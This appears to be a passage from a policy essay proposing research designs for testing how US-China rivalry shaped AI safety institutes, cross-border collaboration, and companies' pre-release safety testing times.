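Institutes in Canada, Japan and Singapore kept the word "safety" in their names and could serve as a rough comparison. If the American centre found more flaws in every category after 2025 and did more work on loss of control, the framing would seem to have strengthened safety research. The case that it distorted the research would be much better if the centre found more flaws in Chinese models while its work on loss of control shrank.

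Researchers could study contact between the two countries by comparing the share of AI safety papers that have authors in both countries with the same share for the rest of AI research. If joint work fell equally in both fields, the cause would probably be general hostility, visas or travel rules. A larger fall in safety research would suggest that officials or universities had come to treat safety research in particular as secret.

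To separate the effects of rivalry between companies from those of rivalry between states, researchers would need to know how long each company tested each model before release, and how far ahead it then was of its nearest American and Chinese competitors. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days, which OpenAI attributed partly to more efficient testing. DeepSeek had released R1 three months earlier, but Google, Anthropic and xAI were also releasing strong models that spring. If companies tend to shorten their tests when an American competitor catches up but not when a Chinese one does, a treaty with China would do little to lengthen them, and an agreement among American companies or a law setting a minimum testing time would do more.
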